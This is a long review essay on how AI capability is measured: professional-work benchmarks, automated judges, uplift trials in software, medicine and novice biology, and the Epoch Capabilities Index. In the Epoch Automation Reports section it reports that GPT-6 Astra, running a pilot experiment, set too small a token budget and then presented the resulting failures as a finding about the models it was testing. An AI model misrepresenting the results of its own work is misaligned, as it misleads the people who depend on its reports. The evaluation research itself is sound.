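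Some of the increase came from better scaffolds. In the July tests, a separate critic agent reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the working agent revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. Agents had up to 24 hours per project and access to more than 30 professional applications. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others, because Fable 5 costs more to run. The center doesn't separate the effects of these changes from those of the models. Using a critic partly addresses the complaint that one-shot tests leave out revision, although the critic has only the brief to work from, while a real client could explain what they want.

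The center also tested whether an AI could replace the human evaluators. It built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate matched people's on four earlier models. On newer models, the judge accepted more than twice as much work as people did (17.9% versus 6.3% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% versus 8.3% for Opus 4.8). One of GPT-5.5's architecture projects shows why automated judging is difficult. The brief asked for a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, and GPT-5.5 made an attractive one with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, and AI agents are still weak at that kind of computer use. The automated judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it may be good enough for comparing them.

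Human evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on RLI at launch, compared with 71% on GDPval. Much of the agreement on RLI could be due to chance, because almost everything the agents produced was unacceptable. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time. When evaluators compared pairs of AI deliverables, choosing one or calling it a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on acceptance to fall as AI work gets more complex.

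The center tried METR's method on RLI, which also has a human completion time for every project. The method doesn't work there because success rates stay flat or rise slightly as projects get longer. Current models can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes when a person would need hours. Even the best model has only 38 successes, so a weak relation could be hard to detect, but there is no sign of the steep decline that METR finds in software. On GDPval, win rates did fall as tasks got longer. How well human time predicts difficulty for AI seems to depend on the mix of work.

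### Preferred and acceptable

GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons on GDPval and completed 1.7% of the projects on RLI. The two tests contain different work. They also measure different things, and that alone can produce a large gap in scores.

Suppose that a model designs windows for ten clients and writes market summaries for ten others. A professional does the same twenty jobs, and a grader compares the results without knowing who did which. The grader prefers the model's work on half the jobs of each kind. Then the clients look at the model's work alone:

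| | Grader prefers the model's work | Client would accept the model's work |
|---|---|---|
| Window designs | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Market summaries | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The model's work is preferred to a professional's 50% of the time on both window designs and market summaries, but a client could rely on it only for the summaries. The window designs look good, but eight have the wrong dimensions, and the grader didn't measure them. Sehwag used a similar example in June to explain why nobody would pay for some attractive AI work. The model's market summaries are all usable, though the professional's are better half the time.

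A preference score is relative to the other piece of work in the pair. An AI's score can be high because the professional did badly or because the grader missed a fault, and low because the professional did very well. An acceptance score depends on the client's standards, which may vary from client to client.

GDPval has some data on how often losing work is still usable. OpenAI took the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts how bad its work was. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including 3% that were catastrophic, meaning that the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use. In about 48%, the new expert found GPT-5's work acceptable but weaker than the human's, and in the other 23%, better. If the work that won was also usable, roughly 82% of GPT-5's deliverables were usable, more than twice its win rate.

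This matters for estimates of how much time AI saves. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R is the time needed to review its work, H is the time the expert would take alone, and w is the probability that the model's work is good enough. They use the win rate for w. For GPT-5, M is about 4.5 minutes, R is 109, H is 404 and w is 0.39, which gives 360 minutes, a saving of only 11% on the expert's 404. A model with a win rate below about 28% would waste the expert's time. But an expert who needed only usable work would redo about 18% of the tasks, not 61%, and the expected time would drop to 186 minutes. Neither figure includes the cost of a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

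GPT-5 would have scored higher on GDPval if the standard had been usable work. Its very low score on RLI must have more to do with the projects, which are longer and involve much more video, 3D modelling and design, and with RLI's requirement that the AI match the professional. Quoting either score as the share of work that AI can do leaves out the type of work tested and the standard used to judge it.

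### Epoch's Automation Reports: 65% and still a failure

In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, RLI and *APEX-Agents* (2026) for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. APEX-Agents is a set of 480 tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on all three benchmarks improve. But they argue that high scores wouldn't mean AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, come with full instructions and require little knowledge of a particular organisation.

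Epoch AI has since tested AI on its own staff's work. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an early experiment in which Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks that people had done at the institute. The agents failed all three. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) expanded this into the Epoch Automation Reports, which test models on tasks that staff do regularly, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. Models have to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Graders use rubrics based on what Epoch expects of its employees, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

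In October 2026, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues call this a failure, since Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. Someone still has to find and fix each mistake, and finding them can take a good understanding of the task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, which a reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed.

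The score also doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the work. The criteria that models meet may be the easy ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Meeting nearly all the criteria is also much easier than meeting all of them. If a task had 20 criteria and a model met each one 97% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 20 on only 54% of its attempts.

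Judgement and taste were weak points too. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic, but the model crammed in so much that the point was hard to see. Epoch's designer made a clean, simple chart from the same request. An automatic check would probably miss this kind of fault.

The Automation Reports are closer to an actual job than GDPval or RLI, but they cover only one small research organisation, and its staff decide what counts as good enough. The average also depends on which tasks stay in the test. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now use AI for part of that work. Dropping tasks once AI can do them leaves more room to measure progress on the rest, but it also holds the average down. A reader who looked only at the 65% would miss a task that AI had largely taken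 over. In a follow-up on 17 November, in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and none met the standard for employees.

### Berkeley's exam: real projects without human graders

Expert grading is slow and expensive. Each GDPval comparison takes an expert over an hour, so making nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks takes about 2,000 hours per model. APEX-Agents instead uses a language model to grade the work against rubrics, according to a survey of professional-work benchmarks in *ShellBench* (2026). A team led from the University of California, Berkeley, relies mainly on scripts for grading.

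For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) worked with more than 250 experts in 55 fields, including finance, law, engineering and education. The experts submitted projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks, and engineers wrote a program to score each one. Often the program first checks for a fatal error, such as a cutting tool that would collide with the part it is making, and gives zero if it finds one. Otherwise it measures quality, such as how closely the finished surface matches the expert's. A language model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about the minority of outputs that need it, such as video clips. The collection has 1,490 tasks, and the team keeps about 90% private so that developers can't train on them.

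The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, got full marks on 24.0% of the public tasks. Claude Code running Fable 5 was close behind at 22.0%. (PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) and other press reports in July gave Codex 26.2%, from an earlier version of the paper.) The public tasks come in three levels of difficulty, and Codex's results on them were:

| Level | Tasks | Full marks | Average score |
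|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

On the easiest level, Codex's average score is almost the same as the 65% that Epoch gave the best models, but Codex completed well under half of the tasks. The hardest level consists of tasks on which most agents score zero, so low results there are partly by design. Averaged over the agents tested, fewer than 1% of attempts at that level earned full marks.

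Codex with GPT-5.5 gets 82% on Terminal-Bench, a popular test of command-line work, but only 23.3% on the tasks in Agents' Last Exam that an agent can attempt from the command line. Sun and colleagues also found that in about three-quarters of its failures, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 had misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach, often writing an improvised script where a professional would have used specialist software. They conclude that agents lack knowledge of the field more than they lack the ability to carry out the steps.

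Scripts make the exam cheaper to repeat than GDPval or RLI, but the team has to reject tasks whose results can't be checked objectively. For example, an expert can't submit "design a role-playing game with monsters" but can ask the agent to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original. The exam therefore has less of the open-ended work on which Epoch's graders found models weakest.

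Yiyou Sun told reporters that the team created the exam to check predictions that AI agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027. The low scores are evidence that the agents of mid-2026 couldn't do much of this work unaided. They are weaker evidence about how agents compare with people, because the main results don't include a pass rate for professionals. The right answers come from each expert's own project, so another expert in the same field, given the same files and graded by the same script, might not get full marks either.

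## Comparing people with AI to people without it

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and METR's time horizons all compare a model working alone with a person working alone. But in much everyday use, people ask a model for a draft, correct parts of it, throw other parts away and ask again, so the result depends on both the person and the model. Uplift studies measure what AI adds when people work this way.

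### The case against solo contests

Researchers usually treat a problem as solved once a system working alone beats a human baseline. In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should instead measure how well people and AI perform together.

Kulveit and colleagues' best argument is that testing a model alone misses skills that matter when it works with people. A good assistant asks questions when a request is unclear, admits when it is unsure and adjusts to what the other person knows. Benchmarks mostly reward confident final answers, so they give a model no credit for these skills. They cite research in which making a model more accurate could make it less useful to the person working with it, because people found the more complex model harder to predict. Solo tests can also understate risk, because misuse involves a person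 working with the AI.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that benchmarks influence what developers build, and that contests against people encourage them to build AI that replaces workers. They base this argument on economic theory about technologies that substitute for labour and technologies that complement it. They don't show that different benchmarks would have led companies to build different products. Even if they are right, their argument is a reason to want a different kind of AI and doesn't cast doubt on existing systems' scores.

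It is also uncertain how much AI use involves people and AI working together. Anthropic's Economic Index, which automatically classifies what people do with the company's models, put 52% of tasks in the category of helping a person with their work, up from 47% in 2025. This is a slim majority, and the data cover only one company's products.

Kulveit and colleagues would keep solo tests as a cheap first screen, try out designs on simulated users, and save studies with real participants for systems close to deployment.

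### How an uplift study works

Most uplift studies are randomised controlled trials, the method medical researchers use to test drugs. The researchers choose a group of people and some tasks, then decide at random who may use AI. They can't just compare people who already use AI with people who don't, because the users may be more skilled, keener or doing easier work. Random assignment balances such differences between the groups on average.

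Researchers can assign each participant to work either with AI or without it throughout, or they can assign individual tasks, so that everyone does some tasks with AI and some without. Assigning tasks makes differences between people matter less and lets a small number of participants provide many comparisons.

The control group works without AI but always has other resources. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies and found that control groups varied widely. Some had only basic internet search, while others could consult human experts or use other software. The same model could show a large uplift if the control group has a textbook and none if it has a good search engine.

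Researchers should choose which outcome to measure before the trial begins. Some studies of programmers counted lines of code, but AI can make code longer without making it do more. It also helps if graders don't know which group the results came from. Participants nearly always know whether they have AI, so their expectations can affect how they work.

The effect size is the difference that AI made, and there are several ways to express it. Suppose that 30 out of 100 people succeed with AI and 20 out of 100 without it. The difference is 10 percentage points. The risk ratio is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, and the odds ratio is (0.30/0.70)/(0.20/0.80), or about 1.7. All three describe the same result, though "1.7 times the odds" sounds more impressive than "10 points". When the outcome is time, the usual measure is the percentage change:

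S = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

If S is −25%, tasks take a quarter less time with AI.

A trial also needs headroom, meaning that the control group's results must leave room for improvement. If 95% of people succeed without AI, even a perfect assistant can raise that rate by only five percentage points. Improvements on very hard tasks can also be difficult to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% at the usual significance level, a trial needs about 290 people in each group. Detecting a doubling from 2% to 4% takes more than 1,100 in each. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, so many of them could have missed effects of this size.

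*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends accepting new claims only if chance alone would produce a result at least as large less than 0.5% of the time, rather than the usual 5%. Small trials will rarely meet this stricter standard.

### Experienced developers: faster in theory

METR ran one of the best-known uplift studies in early 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The tasks behind METR's time horizons suit someone with little context, but here it studied how AI affects people who know their projects very well. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

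Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with even odds, to allow or forbid AI. The developers recorded their screens, reported their own times and received $150 an hour. Together they completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mainly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

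AI made them slower, which almost nobody had expected:

| | Effect of AI on time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). But the developers misjudged how AI affected those times, and weeks of using it hardly changed their minds. This is a strong reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

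Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it when it didn't help. They already knew their code very well. The projects were large and complicated, and much of what contributors needed to know was not written down. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

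The estimate is imprecise because the study had only 16 developers. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% slower, so the result would not meet the stricter standard in the guidelines. The slowdown was 34% in the plain averages, but Becker and colleagues reduced it to 19% because the tasks on which developers could use AI happened to be slightly harder. They also warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well save time.

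### The follow-up and the missing tasks

In August 2025, METR began a larger study with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new developers worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

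METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. By then, many developers did not want to do half their work without AI, so some of those who expected it to help them most did not take part. One of the original developers wanted to help but hesitated, saying, "I really like using AI!" METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

The choice of tasks created a similar problem. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI would cut the total from ten hours to eight, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the study, the measured saving is zero. Random assignment can't correct this, because it happens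 after the developer has chosen the tasks.

Task time had become harder to measure. Some developers started an AI agent on one task and worked on something else while they waited, so it wasn't clear how many minutes to count. Others were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

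METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and studies in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. Both have drawbacks. Fixed tasks would prevent developers from holding back tasks that suit AI, but the original study was valuable partly because developers did real work they had chosen themselves.

Some researchers estimate uplift from records of finished work instead. Epoch AI looked at the code that contributors added to OpenAI's Codex project and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. By these estimates, one contributor's output would have taken more than 24 hours to reproduce on a small but growing share of days. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled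 researchers' overall output, though others at METR disagree.

Both figures cover recent models, and neither required anyone to work without AI, but neither has a control group. Kwa's estimate is also based on counting lines of code, so Kwa has to assume that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Better tools probably explain a large part of the gap between Kwa's estimate and METR's 2025 result, but the methods differ too much to determine how large.

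### Medical advice: the model knows, the user doesn't

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial of whether chatbots help the public make medical decisions. The 1,298 participants, recruited in the UK, each read one or two of ten short scenarios about a patient at home. They then chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might be responsible. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

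The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot based on a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
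|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot did about as well as chatbot users at choosing what to do. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users, a difference that easily meets the guidelines' stricter standard.

The conversations show why the models' knowledge often didn't reach users' answers. Bean and colleagues read 30 of them and found that in 16, the user's first message left out important information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models named a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, depending on the model, but users often failed to include it in their answers. A typical conversation contained about two suggestions. Only a third of suggestions were correct, and users were barely better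 than chance at picking them out. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The comparison between models and users wasn't entirely equal. The models received a complete written description, while users had to decide what to tell the chatbot. The scoring also favoured long answers, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and users named only 1.33 conditions on average. But neither point explains why people with a chatbot did worse than people with a search engine, since both groups started from the same scenarios and had their answers marked the same way.

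Exam questions and simulated patients would not have predicted how real users performed. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o. These did better than real people, and their scores at naming conditions were unrelated to real users' scores. This is a problem for Kulveit and colleagues' plan to use simulated users for early screening. They accept that current simulations miss much of how real users behave, but this evidence suggests that a simulation could even favour the wrong design.

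More knowledgeable users can benefit much more from AI. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 medical students to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, 85.3% succeeded with the model and nobody did without it. The students may have known which details mattered and which suggestions to reject. The cases were also hard enough to leave a lot of room for improvement, while Bean and colleagues used common conditions that many people could look up. The two trials also used different models, so users' knowledge may not fully explain the difference in results.

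### Novices in biology

Many uplift studies focus on biology, because governments and AI companies want to know whether models could help untrained people do dangerous work, and some companies define their danger thresholds by uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Active Site, reports the largest laboratory trial so far. The trial gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks without human guidance. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

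The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI managed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

AI may still have made a difference, since so few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting one. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

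The rest of the data showed signs of a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and 68.8% of them succeeded at the easiest core task, compared with 55.3% of people without it. People with AI also got further through the steps of each task. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one analysis, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. Its most useful result is the upper limit of that range, which makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely.

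Among participants with AI, opinion of it fell over the weeks, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because videos show how to do hands-on tasks.

Results are very different when the work is on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts. A review of this research, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reports that they were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only group. The review interprets the contrast between the two trials as a sign that AI helps more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. This is plausible, because a novice working on a screen can submit whatever the model suggests, but a novice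 in a laboratory still has to carry it out.

Earlier trials were mostly smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares them in a table. A 2024 OpenAI trial had 100 participants and found a mild uplift at most, while a 2025 Anthropic laboratory study had only eight and found no evidence of uplift. Failing to find an effect with so few people is weak evidence that there is none.

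### Costly, slow and soon out of date

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. In its lessons from the trial, METR (2026) argues that money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such a study, since building a leading biology benchmark can cost as much. But a benchmark is cheap to rerun on the next model, while a trial needs new participants each time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI companies start with benchmarks and staff surveys to track how AI affects research, because trials take significantly more effort. METR's first developer study gives reason to be cautious about the surveys.

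AI also changes faster than researchers can publish. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026, when none of their three models was near the frontier. Two new models became available to the Active Site participants during the trial, so people still working in the last weeks had better help than those who had finished. The February account proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that companies run on each new model. It acknowledges that this works only if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release.

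Keeping AI away from the control group is getting harder as well. Search engines now include AI answers, which Active Site had to block. Participants can also use a chatbot at home, whereas *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that the control group in a drug trial usually can't get the drug. In Active Site's study, only four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

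Some developers now compare people using one model with people using another. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a planning exercise on paper in which some novices used an early version of Beam and others used Kimi K3, a rival model. The sample was too small for a clear result. This kind of comparison can help a company learn whether its release would add to what is already available, but it can't by itself show how much either model helps compared with having neither.

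Short training could make AI look less useful than it is. Active Site's participants had four hours of instruction in using language models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture to ask what was going wrong. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expects a complete novice to gain little at first but perhaps much more after six months of practice. Another notes that people often confuse how much a model helps users today with how much it will help once they have had years to learn to use it. A trial of a few weeks mainly measures the first. But more use isn't the same as more skill, and the Active Site participants who used AI most were not clearly more successful.

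*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study, argues that researchers running these trials should concentrate on describing how AI changes the way people work rather than aim for statistical certainty. Such description was useful in the medical trial, where the transcripts showed what had gone wrong. But the researchers knew that something had gone wrong only because they had a control group and enough participants to see the difference.

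### Systems that act alone

Uplift can be low even when a model is very capable, because the person using it may limit the result. The chatbot users in Bean and colleagues' study scored low, and their scores alone would wrongly suggest that the models knew little about common illnesses. Those scores would also be a poor guide to how well a system would do if it received complete medical records and acted on them directly, because it wouldn't depend on a patient to describe the symptoms.

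The developer study has the same limit, because it measured how AI affected the speed of people doing the work themselves. Becker and colleagues mention early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution to similar tasks on their own, though they tended to leave out tests and documentation. A project could therefore benefit from giving agents work that no one has time for, even if AI slows its developers down on the work they do themselves.

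High uplift doesn't prove that a model can work alone either. The medical students may have done well with AI because they could catch its mistakes, which no one would do for a model working on its own. Uplift studies also can't show what a system would do without supervision, because a person sets the goal, reads the output and decides when to stop.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest a broader trial that would give the same real software problems to people alone, AI alone, people working with AI in real time, and people who hand work to AI and review it later. Of the three main trials described here, only the medical one tested the models alone on the same tasks, and Bean and colleagues added that part after registering their plan.

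## The case for tests without realism or a human comparison

People are the main expense in every method described so far. Someone has to attempt METR's tasks, grade GDPval's deliverables or spend eight weeks in a laboratory, and graders and trial participants have to repeat their work for each new model. Controlled tests avoid most of this cost. Researchers give a model problems with known answers, under fixed conditions, and compare its score only with other models' scores. Progress in AI has added another argument for these tests, because on some tasks the people researchers can afford to hire now do much worse than the models.

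### Cheap, repeatable and easy to control

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. The answers are numbers that would be very hard to guess. Running all 50 problems on GPT-6 Astra cost $116, and anyone can repeat the test on future models.

A controlled test also lets researchers change one condition at a time. Chandra and colleagues had each agent attempt the problems once with web search and once without. Astra solved 49 with search and 46 without, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both times. Because many of the problems depend on formulas from published papers, they infer from the similar scores that the models have memorised large parts of the literature. This would be hard to learn by watching physicists use AI at work, where the web is always available.

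Short tasks also give steadier scores, because researchers can run more of them. If a model succeeds half the time, its score has a standard error of 11 percentage points on 20 independent tasks and 1.6 points on 1,000. Collections of long, realistic tasks are usually small, so each task has a large effect on the score. METR's Joel Becker told Timothy Lee in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that adding or removing a single task could have moved Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon to eight or 20 hours.

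For some questions, a human score would add nothing. A researcher can find out whether open-weight models, which anyone can download, are catching up with closed ones just by comparing the two. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model in October was about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. A government could use that gap to estimate how much time it has to prepare after a closed model shows a new ability.

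### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

That comparison uses a cybersecurity version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which tracks AI progress without any human unit. In the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This is less than a fifth of the possible combinations, because most models have only ever taken a few of the tests. The researchers then estimated how capable each model and how hard each benchmark would have to be to produce those scores, much as an exam board compares students who sat different papers. The formula is

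expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

Suppose that two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1 and that the first has a difficulty of 120. An old model that scores 50% on the first benchmark has a capability of 120, and a newer model that scores 73% has a capability of 130. If the newer model scores 27% on the second benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty must be 140. A third model that scores 73% on the second benchmark has a capability of 150, which is 30 points above the old model, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

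In practice, the slopes differ and Epoch estimates everything together. A steep slope means that a benchmark separates models of similar capability well but is of little use for others. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
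| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The formula depends only on differences between models and benchmarks, so the scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included in the index, because a score near 0% or 100% doesn't show how far the model's ability is from the benchmark's difficulty. In 2026, Epoch adopted a Bayesian version, which gives each model a range of plausible values. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents the change as a way to better justify the uncertainty estimates.

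Fitting the original index took seconds, and the results agree well with METR's much more expensive ones. Ho and colleagues used their capability scores to predict the logarithm of models' time horizons and got an R² of 0.85. Single benchmarks with enough data for the same test had a median R² of 0.62. They also found that the best models began to improve almost twice as fast around April 2024, close to the speed-up that METR found using human times. However, in simulated data with no speed-up, their method still detected one 38% of the time on average.

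*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) builds another scale in a similar way, using benchmark results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The paper reports that this scale ranks models much as the company's own index does, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.99. Some agreement is inevitable because both draw on the same results.

### What an ECI score means

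Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The number is meaningless on its own, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

There are several ways to translate it. Epoch AI publishes a chart that converts an ECI value into expected scores on individual benchmarks, which helps readers who know what those benchmarks involve. Ho and colleagues suggest using familiar models as a yardstick, so that o1-mini is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4. They also offer a conversion into time horizons in minutes:

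time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Here C is on the paper's original scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The formula gives GPT-4 a horizon of about four minutes and GPT-5 one of about three hours. This translation is the easiest to understand, but its meaning depends on how long tasks took the people METR timed.

A point also may not be worth the same everywhere on the scale. Epoch says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has units like this. A degree Celsius is the same amount of heat at any temperature, but a benchmark point could stand for a small or a huge improvement in ability. If Lewis is right, an index can rank models but can't establish whether progress is speeding up. Human time has the same problem, as the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes in METR's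 data shows.

A single number also hides differences between abilities. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led the index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. But Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra at 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, behind Fable's 167 for software. These separate scores can't show which ability is improving faster, because Epoch rescales each one to match the general index, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

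Faults in the benchmarks also affect the index. Developers can train their models to do well on popular benchmarks. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch had graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge four more. The index also depends on choices in the calculation. In Ho and colleagues' version, splitting a benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty would make it count about twice as much. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) criticises the new version's treatment of perfect scores, which Epoch has to lower to 99.9% before it can fit the model.

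### Tasks too long to time

METR's horizons are easier to interpret than ECI, but the human times behind them are getting harder to collect. Timothy Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, since METR pays baseliners $50 an hour or more. METR typically collects about four attempts per task, which would cost $32,000, and some would probably fail. Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle than money. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers for several weeks of work, because they might have to leave their jobs.

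METR already uses many tasks that lack usable human timings. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, or about 66, use an expert's figure instead. METR either couldn't obtain timings for these tasks or judged the ones it had invalid, for example because too few people had succeeded.

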